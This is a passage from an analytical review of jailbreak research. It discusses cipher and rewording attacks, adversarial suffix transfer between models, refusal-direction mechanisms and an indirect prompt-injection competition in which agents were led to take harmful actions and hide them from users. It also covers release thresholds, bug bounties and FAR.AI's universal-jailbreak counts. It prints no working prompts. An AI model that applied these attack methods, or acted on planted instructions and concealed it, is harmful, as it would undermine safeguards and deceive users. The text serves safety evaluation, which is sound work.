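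The full results also raise doubt about whether the cipher made the attack work. On all three models, the best result came from a setting in which the cipher left every letter unchanged, so the model received examples of this cipher followed by the request in plain text. On Mistral, the six settings of this kind produced 69 percent of all the successes. The study did not test the plain requests without the examples, so it can't show how much the attack added.

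### Whether the variants break different requests

Maple and colleagues interpret a union well above the best single rate as evidence that the variants are complementary, meaning that they succeed on different requests. In a weak sense this is true by definition, since the union can exceed the best rate only if another variant breaks a request that the best one missed. It is more useful to ask whether the variants overlap less than they would by chance.

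Let $p_i$ be the share of requests broken at setting $i$. If the best setting breaks every request that any other setting breaks, the union equals the largest $p_i$. If no two settings break the same request, it equals the sum of the rates. Between these extremes is the union for independent successes, which follows from the best-of-K formula with a different rate for each attempt:

$$U_{\text{ind}} = 1-\prod_{i}(1-p_i).$$

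On Llama, the union could have been anywhere from 17 to 97 percent. Independence would give 64 percent. Even without the individual rates, a reader could work out from the mean that independence implies at least

$$1-(1-0.027)^{36} \approx 63\%,$$

because unequal rates with the same mean can only raise the figure. The observed union was 43 percent, so the successes were bunched on the same requests. They were also bunched on Qwen. On Mistral, independence predicts almost 100 percent, so the observed 100 percent is no evidence of complementary variants.

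In the researchers' other attack, a second model rewrites the request using one of three templates, and the templates' successes were closer to independent. With one round of rewriting, at least one template succeeded on 48 percent of requests to Mistral, compared with the 49 percent expected if the templates were independent. With three rounds, the figure was 88 percent, compared with an expected 93 percent. Trying several templates helps an attacker, but no template was especially effective on the requests that the others missed.

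The union over 36 settings can exceed the best setting's rate even if the settings have no effect, because sampling one response per setting also gives each request 36 random draws. Suppose half the requests succeed 5.4 percent of the time at any setting and the other half never do. The mean success rate would be 2.7 percent and the expected union 43 percent, the same as on Llama. The settings did matter in reality, since some never worked and others succeeded on 17 percent of requests. But the mean and the union can't show that different settings broke different requests. To test that, the researchers could have sent each request 36 times at the best setting and compared the resulting union with the one across settings.

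Judging errors accumulate in a union as they do in a best-of-K rate. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) examined how a widely used safety classifier scored different wordings of the same refusal. The average score stayed between about 0.96 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for some prompts, changing the wording moved the score by more than 0.9. If refusals are worded differently under different settings, some of the additional successes could be judging errors.

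### Rewording the harmful request itself

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) included a resampling control of this kind in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Five models each received every form of each request once, at temperature zero. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful response, with the last column calculated from the rates for the individual forms.

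| Model | Worst single form | Union of five forms | Union if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 15.1% | 20.5% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 20.0% | 25.1% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 13.5% | 16.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 7.0% | 12.4% | 26% |

No form was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the statistically significant changes made harmful responses less common. But different requests drew harmful responses in different forms, so for all five models, the share of requests that drew one in at least one form was higher than the share in the worst single form. Successful attacks were again clustered. Three of the four rewordings used the same translation software, which may have made them more alike than rewordings from separate sources would be.

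For the control, the researchers sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The responses varied in wording, but no request that got a safe response the first time got an unsafe one later, so resampling can't explain the higher unions for these two models at temperature zero. The researchers did not run the control on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap between the union and the worst form. They also argue that the unions are too far below the independent figure to come from repeated draws. That argument is weak, because successes from repeated draws of one wording can also be concentrated on the easiest requests, as in the Llama example.

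A reworded request might also have lost its harmful meaning. A judge rated 92 to 94 percent of the translated and paraphrased requests as preserving the original intent, but only 82 percent of the indirect questions. Excluding the requests that did not preserve it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's union only slightly, from 27.8 to 25.9 percent. Rewording also led to mistaken refusals. For 6 to 18 percent of 250 harmless requests, the models answered the original but refused at least one rewording.

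Translation can raise or lower an attack's success rate. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) adapted 200 harmful requests into 60 languages, replacing some of the specific terms. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the English originals but with 13.7 percent of the translated versions. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, complied with 13.0 percent of the originals but only 5.3 percent of the translated versions.

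*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports the largest effect. Golchin and Wetter first removed near-duplicates from AdvBench, which left only 207 of its 520 requests, so the original set already contained many rewordings. They then had a model rewrite each request without words that sound harmful. The average success rate over ten models rose from 3.9 to 87.5 percent, and on Gemini 3 Pro it rose from 1.9 to 82.6 percent. They conclude that models refuse largely because of trigger words. But they also moved many requests from the real world into a game or a story, and a fictional setting is itself a common attack.

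A narrower experiment found much smaller effects. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that replacing words in harmful requests to five Qwen3.5 models reduced refusals by 8 to 20 percentage points but raised the share of harmful responses by at most 2.6 points. Trigger words may therefore explain many refusals without explaining why a model gives harmful help. The two studies used different models and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive. To measure how much of the rise in Golchin and Wetter's study came from the fiction, researchers could remove the trigger words from its requests, keep the real-world setting, and test the same ten models.

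## Attacks that carry over from one model to another

An attack that survives rewording may still depend on the particular model. One way to check is to test for transfer, which is the success of an attack on a request or model it wasn't built for. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds. In transfer within a model, an attack built for one request also works on other requests to the same model. In transfer between models, an attack built on one model also works on another, with the same request or a new one. If an attack built for a request about fraud also works on forty other requests to the same model, that model has a broad weakness. If the attack works on models from three companies, the weakness may have the same cause in all three.

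### Suffixes that transferred in 2023 and failed in 2024

The early evidence came from suffixes, the strings of characters that GCG finds and adds to the end of a request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) reported that suffixes built using two small open models, Vicuna 7B and 13B, also worked on commercial models. The success rate was 87.9 percent on GPT-3.5, 66 percent on Google's PaLM-2 and 53.6 percent on GPT-4, but 2.1 percent on Claude 2.

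Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found such transfer unreliable. They tested 13 open models and measured how much the suffixes raised the success rate above that of plain requests. Suffixes built on Vicuna and a similar model produced an average increase of zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, all of which had more thorough safety training. Suffixes also didn't transfer reliably between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction. However, those built on Llama 2 13B raised the success rate on that model by only four percentage points, so there was little to transfer. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of the 2023 results, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, and they don't rule out transferable suffixes for the resistant models.

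Transfer within a model was more common. On models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example responses, most suffixes also worked on new requests, including requests from four other test sets. An attack that works on many requests to one model can therefore still fail on another model.

### Transfer between leading models of 2025

More recent studies have tried attacks on much stronger models. *JailBound* (2026) built attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024. The attacks succeeded 20.8 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5 percent on GPT-4.1 and 36.2 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

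Such rates depend heavily on the threshold for success. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 attacks that had scored 5, the highest harm score, on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and replayed them on GPT-5. Twenty-eight scored at least 4, but only seven scored 5.

Success rates for transferred attacks also mean little without the rate for requests with no attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested images built to attack a small open model on other models. On GPT-5, 26 percent of requests succeeded with the image, compared with 24 percent without it. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the image lowered the rate from 30 to 20 percent.

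*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger comparison, based on a public competition. The 464 participants planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most cases the agent had to carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models.

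How well attacks transferred depended heavily on which model they had first broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, succeeded 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

A resistant model filters out weak attacks. If attacks differed only in strength, and models only in the strength needed to break them, an attack that broke a resistant model would also break every weaker one. The competition's results don't fit this pattern exactly, but some attacks that failed to transfer may have been unreliable, since attacks don't always work twice even on the same model. When the organisers reran attacks on the same Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half succeeded.

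Some of the transfer may come from the participants, who could see what worked on one model and adapt it to others. An attack recorded against Opus 4.5 may therefore have been developed first against another model. One participant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks, which together succeeded on nine models.

### Strong attacks and similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for what predicts transfer between models. They disguised 313 harmful requests in 33 ways, which gave 10,329 inputs. They sent these to 20 open models of 2024 from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and drew ten responses to each input from each model. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. If the scores are $J_1, \dots, J_{10}$, the attack's strength $\mu$ and success $\delta$ on that model are

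$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J_j, \qquad \delta = \max_j J_j.$$

An attack that draws nine refusals and one fully harmful answer has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. For each prompt, the researchers found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations and recorded a link to each. They did this separately in each model. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two models' sets of links, the similarity is

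$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|},$$

the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If two models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbours, they share 50 links out of 150, and the similarity is 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse.

Twenty models make 380 ordered pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated how well an attack's strength on the first model predicted whether its success on the second would reach 0.5. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that an attack that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than an attack that failed on the second. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

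No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so similarity looks more like a sufficient condition for transfer than a necessary one. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The AUROC measures how well one model ranks attacks for another, so it can be high even if few attacks transfer. An attack that is strong on every model also raises the AUROC for every pair, whether or not the two models are similar. The researchers averaged the two directions for each pair, which leaves 190 distinct values and hides any asymmetry between models.

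To test whether similarity causes transfer, they used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's responses. They trained the imitator in each of three pairs of models from different families, using only the imitated model's responses to harmless prompts. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, so the share of neighbours in common rose from about 44 to 59 percent. Attacks that were strong on the imitator after training had higher average success on the imitated model than attacks that were strong on the imitator before training.

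The attacks and the imitated model stayed the same in that test. The improvement came entirely from which attacks counted as strong on the imitator, which shows that the imitator had become a better guide to the other model's weaknesses. In a second test, closer to what an attacker would do, the researchers built new suffixes on the source models before and after distillation. They found that the suffixes built after distillation transferred better at every level of strength they examined.

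This is good evidence that making a source model more like its target helps attacks transfer. It is weaker evidence that the measured similarity is the cause, because distillation changes other things too, and the gains in transfer did not closely follow the gains in similarity. A useful control would train the same source model on a third model's responses. If attacks then transferred to the original target just as well, resemblance to the target would not be the explanation.

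### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. For each of four open models from 2023 and 2024, they built 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 observations for each regression.

Their explanation relies on the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found by comparing a model's representations of harmful and harmless requests. At a chosen layer of the model, it is the difference between the two averages:

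$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding this vector to the representation of a harmless request tends to make the model refuse, and removing it from a harmful one tends to make the model comply. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the representation of a harmful request and $\mathbf{a}'$ its representation with a suffix attached, the suffix's push away from refusal is

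$$\text{push} = \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{v}.$$

A large push means that the request now resembles a harmless one along this direction.

The push predicted transfer within all four models. In Ball and colleagues' mixed-effects regressions, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push was associated with odds of success about 3.6 times as high on Llama 3.2 1B and 35 times as high on Llama 2 7B. When the regressions included other features, the push remained the strongest predictor for every model except Vicuna. For Vicuna, a stronger predictor was how far the plain request already pointed in the refusal direction.

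By contrast, similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5 percent of the variation on any model. This makes sense if a suffix works mainly by weakening a refusal signal that all harmful requests trigger. *AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar pattern on Mistral 7B, where suffixes built for cybercrime requests succeeded on 48 percent of cybercrime targets but on 100 percent of misinformation targets. That test used only 15 suffixes across five topics, and some topics may have been easier to attack.

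The regressions can't prove that the push causes success, so Ball and colleagues changed the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.4 percent to 2.1 percent at the best of six settings. The increase is in the predicted direction, but it is small, comes from only 20 requests and may partly reflect the choice of the best setting.

Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is harder to break, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. The push predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few suffixes succeeded from Qwen to Llama to identify any predictor.

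### Attacks on a model's internals

Someone with full access to a model can skip the input and alter its internal representations directly. Such attacks seldom transfer, and Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second model computes the same outputs but uses different internal coordinates. Its representation is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its weights are $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel:

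$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both models. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal representation, the first model's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, which are equal only if the coordinates happen to line up. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the strongest internal attack on the first model affects the second, on average, about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as much. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B's representations, that is 1.2 percent, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one.

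Real models differ by more than a rotation, but the experiments fit the explanation. Internal attacks mostly failed to transfer between independently developed language models, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model with different amounts and kinds of further training. Gupta and colleagues compared the models' representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was above 0.9 between the 13 versions and below 0.05 between independent models.

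The same idea may explain why two research groups in 2024 could not get image attacks to transfer between models that accept both images and text. In many of these models, an adapter converts the image into a representation for the language model, and adapters differ from model to model. An image attack therefore behaves like an internal attack, even though the image is an input.

Rotating a model's representations wouldn't change which of them are nearest neighbours. Two models could therefore have a similarity of 1 on Angell and colleagues' measure even if internal attacks built for either one fail on the other. Such a failure is little evidence that the two models have different weaknesses.

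### Which models are close relatives

A shared family name is an unreliable guide to whether an attack will carry over from one model to another. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's Gemma models. Of the attacks in collections built against Gemma 3, 33.7 percent produced harmful answers from Gemma 3 but only 2.4 percent did so from Gemma 4, so at most about 7 percent of the working attacks carried over. In other cases, attacks do carry over within a family. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an automated attacker trained against gpt-oss-20b succeeded 84 percent of the time on that model and 75 percent of the time on the larger gpt-oss-120b.

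Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the possible sources of resemblance between models. They compared 150 small models based on 25 sets of training data. Each set was used in three separate runs of pretraining, the initial training on text. Two copies of each resulting model then received the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. The researchers sent every model 3,212 disguised harmful requests, 20 times each. In the table, a reliable break is an input that a model failed to refuse at least 90 percent of the time.

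| What the two models share | Correlation of their non-refusal rates | Reliable breaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a pretraining run mattered much more than sharing data. The same attack template worked best on both models in 67 percent of pairs from the same run, but in 27 percent of pairs that shared only their data. Models adapted from the same open model are therefore likely to share many weaknesses, and the CVE rules on shared code don't clearly cover such models.

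Even the models in the last row of the table are related, because all 150 had the same architecture and the same kind of safety training. Part of the correlation also arises because almost any model refuses the plainest requests and breaks under the strongest templates. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effects of template and request on a subset of the inputs, the extra correlation from sharing a run rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The models had at most a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for commercial models.

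Outside testers seldom know how a company trained its models, but they can compare the models' responses. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) did this for 82 models from 24 providers in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. For most categories of request, the similarity of responses predicted a model's overall susceptibility better than its provider's average did. They didn't test whether similar models break on the same attacks, so their measure is a promising but unproven way to choose a second model to test.

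### How much a second model adds

A tester might consider three explanations for an attack that works repeatedly on one model. The weakness may be general, arising from something that many models share, such as the way they represent harmful requests. It may be shared only by closely related models. Or it may exist only in this version.

The tester can now try the attack on a close relative or on a dissimilar model. Suppose the attack works on the relative with probability 0.8 if the weakness is general or specific to the lineage, and 0.1 if it is specific to the version. Suppose also that it works on the dissimilar model with probability 0.6 if the weakness is general, and 0.05 otherwise. If the three explanations start out equally probable, the results change their probabilities as follows.

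| Result | General | Lineage | This version only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the close relative | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Works on the dissimilar model | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| Works on both | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Fails on the close relative | 15% | 15% | 69% |
| Fails on the dissimilar model | 17% | 41% | 41% |

If the attack works on the relative, the weakness is much less likely to be peculiar to one version. But that success is equally likely whether the weakness is general or limited to the lineage, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 0.8/0.8, or 1. Success on the dissimilar model favours a general weakness by a ratio of 0.6/0.05, or 12. If the attack has already worked on one relative, testing a second adds even less evidence.

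The second model must also be hard to break. If half of all attacks work on it for unrelated reasons, the ratio drops from 12 to 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, no matter how different it is from the first. In the competition, 53 percent of the selected attacks worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5, so success on Opus would usually be far more informative. Tester B, with the budget to try one more model, should pick a dissimilar one on which most attacks fail.

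A table of high success rates can be misleading. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) searched for attacks against several defences and tried the attacks from each search on all of them. The defence being tested accounted for 97.7 percent of the variance in success, while the search that produced the attacks accounted for only 0.7 percent. Attacks worked almost as well on other defences as on the one they were built to beat, but the searches had found hardly anything specific to a defence that could transfer.

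A lenient judge can also make models appear to share a weakness. Mitra found that counting every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack overstated transfer between Gemma generations by a factor of 6 to 16. Even when an attack does transfer, that doesn't identify the shared cause. Angell and colleagues attribute transfer to the way models represent text in general, while Ball and colleagues point to a more specific refusal signal, and both could be right.

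When an attack fails to transfer, the original model is no safer, and Tester A's transcript is still proof that the attack worked there. In the table, failure on the dissimilar model lowers the probability of a general weakness from 33 to 17 percent. The weakness may still be general, because the attack may have failed due to an extra filter, a cipher that the second model can't read, or chance. Failure is also common. In a comparison in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, the most transferable attack succeeded only about 43 percent of the time on average. Before interpreting a failure, the tester should resend the attack to the original model, because an attack that works there half the time can't be expected to do much better elsewhere.

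A model may still be vulnerable to other attacks when those taken from another model fail against it. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but participants in the same competition broke Opus 4.5 with different attacks.

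## Using the evidence to patch, compare and release models

The more harm a wrong decision could do, the more evidence it needs. A single transcript can justify blocking one kind of request for a day, but releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon takes much more evidence.

### How much evidence a release needs

Kaur derives a threshold for release from two costs. Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of releasing a model that is really unsafe, and $C_{FP}$ the cost of needlessly delaying one that is acceptable. The loss ratio is $L = C_{FN}/C_{FP}$. With $H_1$ for elevated risk, $H_0$ for acceptable risk and $r$ for the test result, release has the lower expected cost when

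$$P(H_1 \mid r)\,C_{FN} \le P(H_0 \mid r)\,C_{FP}.$$

Rearranged, this means that the odds of elevated risk after the test must be no higher than $1/L$. Those odds are the odds before the test, $O_0$, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the developer should release the model only if

$$\Lambda(r) \le \tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds. Then $L = 100$, $O_0 = 1$ and $\tau = 0.01$. The test result must be at most a hundredth as probable for a risky model as for an acceptable one, which leaves about a 1 percent chance that the model is risky. If risky models fail on 1 percent of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.5 percent, 915 independent prompts without a failure are enough. If acceptable models still fail half as often as risky ones, the regulator needs 9,204 prompts when risky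 models fail on 0.1 percent and 92,097 when they fail on 0.01 percent. Three failed campaigns by the red team in Kaur's earlier example would also be enough, because each one divides the odds by nine.

A regulator who started from odds of 1 to 4 would have a threshold of 0.04 and need 639 prompts instead of 915. Whoever chooses $L$ and $O_0$ therefore strongly influences the decision, and Kaur wants evaluators to publish both numbers.

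The rule assumes that releasing an acceptable model does no harm, even though an "acceptable" model here still fails half as often as a risky one. If acceptable models instead failed a hundredth as often, the number of prompts needed would fall from 9,204 to about 4,650, so rare harms would still require very large tests. The rule also considers only release or delay, but a developer can give vetted users access first.

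A weak result can change the decision if the odds are close to the threshold. Suppose earlier tests have lowered the odds of elevated risk to 1 to 150, and $L$ is still 100. Release is narrowly justified. If one failure then doubles the odds to 1 to 75, the developer should wait, even though the model is probably still acceptable.

### Acting on one report

The same logic applies to urgent repairs, except that the developer now needs a reason to act. If ignoring a real flaw would do 100 times as much harm as a needless temporary block, the block is worthwhile once the odds that the flaw is real exceed 1 to 100. One severe failure easily meets that standard if somebody has reproduced it, and an unconfirmed report may meet it too. Withdrawing the whole model does far more harm than a temporary block. If ignoring the flaw would do only twice as much harm as a needless withdrawal, the odds must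 exceed 1 to 2. The US government and Anthropic could therefore have agreed on the evidence about Fable 5 and still disagreed about shutting it down.

Decisions like these also depend on how severe the failure is. Anthropic points out that developers and governments lack an agreed way to describe severity. Its draft scale for cyberattack jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Quartz (2026) lists the four criteria as capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability. A specialist who knows what other tools can do could judge capability gain, and much of the ease of weaponization, from one good transcript. Judging breadth requires more base requests, and discoverability requires some idea of how long the jailbreak took to find.

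Some reports apparently get no assessment. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to Grok's developer in October 2025. He included redacted evidence of clear instructions for a chemical weapon but received only an automated reply. More variants would have added little to the case for urgent review.

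### Breadth and bug bounties

After any emergency block, the developer has to choose which weaknesses to repair first, and breadth matters more at this stage. If two attacks produce equally dangerous answers, the one that works on forty requests should normally come before the one that works on a single request.

OpenAI's bounties for biological risks reward breadth directly. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all ten safety questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. This smaller prize in effect rewarded union coverage, since different prompts could work on different questions. A single prompt that works on all ten questions is more likely to work on another question than prompts that each work on only some of them.

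OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and limited testing to the desktop version of Codex, its coding tool. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The company may pay smaller amounts for partial successes, at its discretion.

Requiring answers to all five questions is a strict test of an attack's breadth but a poor measure of its reliability. An attack that works 75 percent of the time on each question, independently, would get all five answers in 24 percent of runs. One that works half the time would do so in 3 percent of runs, so a persistent participant could eventually succeed with it on all five. OpenAI could tell the two attacks apart by rerunning the winning prompt several times.

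The number of rewarded reports is also a poor way to compare companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require confidentiality agreements and grade submissions by criteria hidden from participants. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is open to anyone and requires no such agreement, but it pays nothing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so they will have no rewarded reports to count even if their safeguards are weak.

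### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

Comparing models takes more data than checking one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails on 1 percent of prompts and one that fails on 0.5 percent. The tester also needs to use the same attacks, number of attempts and definition of success for each model.

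FAR.AI's July 2026 test came close to this. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a fictional document, and 21 are additions to the attack, such as a persona or a claim of authority. Another 17 transform the content, for example with a cipher, and the remaining six are fixed follow-up messages. Each variant has one core strategy and at most one transformation, which still allows more than 100 million combinations.

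The researchers drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly across the core strategies. An experienced red teamer built the other 500, choosing combinations that tend to work. An attack counted as universal if it passed both earlier rounds of testing and then succeeded on at least 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

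| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Grok looks 3.5 times as vulnerable as Gemini under random search but only 1.7 times as vulnerable to the expert's variants. The order is the same, but the size of the difference depends on the attacker. Raw counts understate the expert's advantage because there were half as many expert variants. On Grok, 77 percent of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones.

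Timm and colleagues also sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times. Grok answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. The attacks therefore account for nearly all of the success on Grok and Gemini.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the test conditions as identical, but they differed slightly. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the others. It limited responses to 8,192 tokens for Gemini, 30,000 for Grok, and 128,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first round, it also ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with medium reasoning, and Grok and Gemini with high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and a higher token limit leaves more room for a harmful answer. Both differences put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, so they can't explain why those two models were the most resistant.

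The dollar figures are much less trustworthy than the ranking of the models, which stayed the same under every change of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried. According to the announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain, but the full report lists no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok or Gemini. The $58 is an average, the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The researchers also estimated what an attacker who wants only one jailbreak would spend, adjusting for near-duplicates. In the four domains other than biology, this was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the cheap first screening, the attacker would spend $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

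### What zero universal jailbreaks bounds

None of the 1,000 random variants passed FAR.AI's test for a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 0.3 percent of variants drawn the same way would pass. This is far below Grok's 6.3 percent. But if all 100 million combinations were equally likely to be drawn, 0.3 percent would still be 300,000 working jailbreaks. The 500 expert variants don't tighten this limit because they weren't drawn at random.

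The $14,000 figure comes from the same limit. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95 percent confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much if a jailbreak exists. That claim is too strong, because their formula gives an average cost. If the average were exactly $14,000, roughly one attacker in ten would find a jailbreak for less than $1,400. An attacker could also copy one from a forum for free.

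The judge's missed successes further weaken some of the zeros as evidence. If the judge missed a third of biology successes at random, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score 67 percent on average and have about an 8 percent chance of reaching 75 percent. Passing was still possible, since ten expert variants passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the lack of biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weak evidence that their safeguards are good. The zeros for cyber are more informative because the judge missed far fewer successes there.

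FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which may succeed where fixed ones fail, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. FAR.AI found none for the same model about two months later, though OpenAI may have improved its safeguards in between. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, so its own leadership does not treat its count of zero as proof of security.

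These successes matter a great deal for a release decision because a determined attacker could repeat them. They do little to change the comparison with Grok and Gemini unless the same experts spend as long on those models.

### Did the expert find the same weaknesses?

Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks on the same weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones. If so, a developer could find most of its model's problems with random search, which takes few resources. The main evidence is a comparison of average success rates for the random and expert variants in each domain on Grok and Gemini. The ten pairs of rates have a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that the ten were in the same order under both methods.

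With only ten pairs, a 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.7 to 0.98, even if the pairs were independent. The pairs also come from only two models, so a general difference between those models could produce much of the correlation. If all five Grok domains ranked above all five Gemini domains under both methods, the expected correlation would be 0.76 even if the order within each model were random.

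The expert also used the same 67 building blocks as the random search, so neither method could reveal a weakness that only a new block would expose. Both methods used the same requests and the same judge, so both would show high success rates in a domain with easy requests and low rates in one where the judge missed many successes. Even when both have high rates in the same domain, they may have found different weaknesses, because a cipher and a fictional scene can both work there for different reasons.

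The results for individual building blocks support the researchers' conclusion more directly. The blocks that the expert used much more often than the random search did all raised success rates in that search. Five blocks that the expert left out had little effect on success rates or lowered them. The expert therefore seems to have known which blocks work, though particular combinations might exploit weaknesses that the individual blocks don't. FAR.AI could test this by training a filter on the successful random variants and checking whether it also stops the expert's variants.

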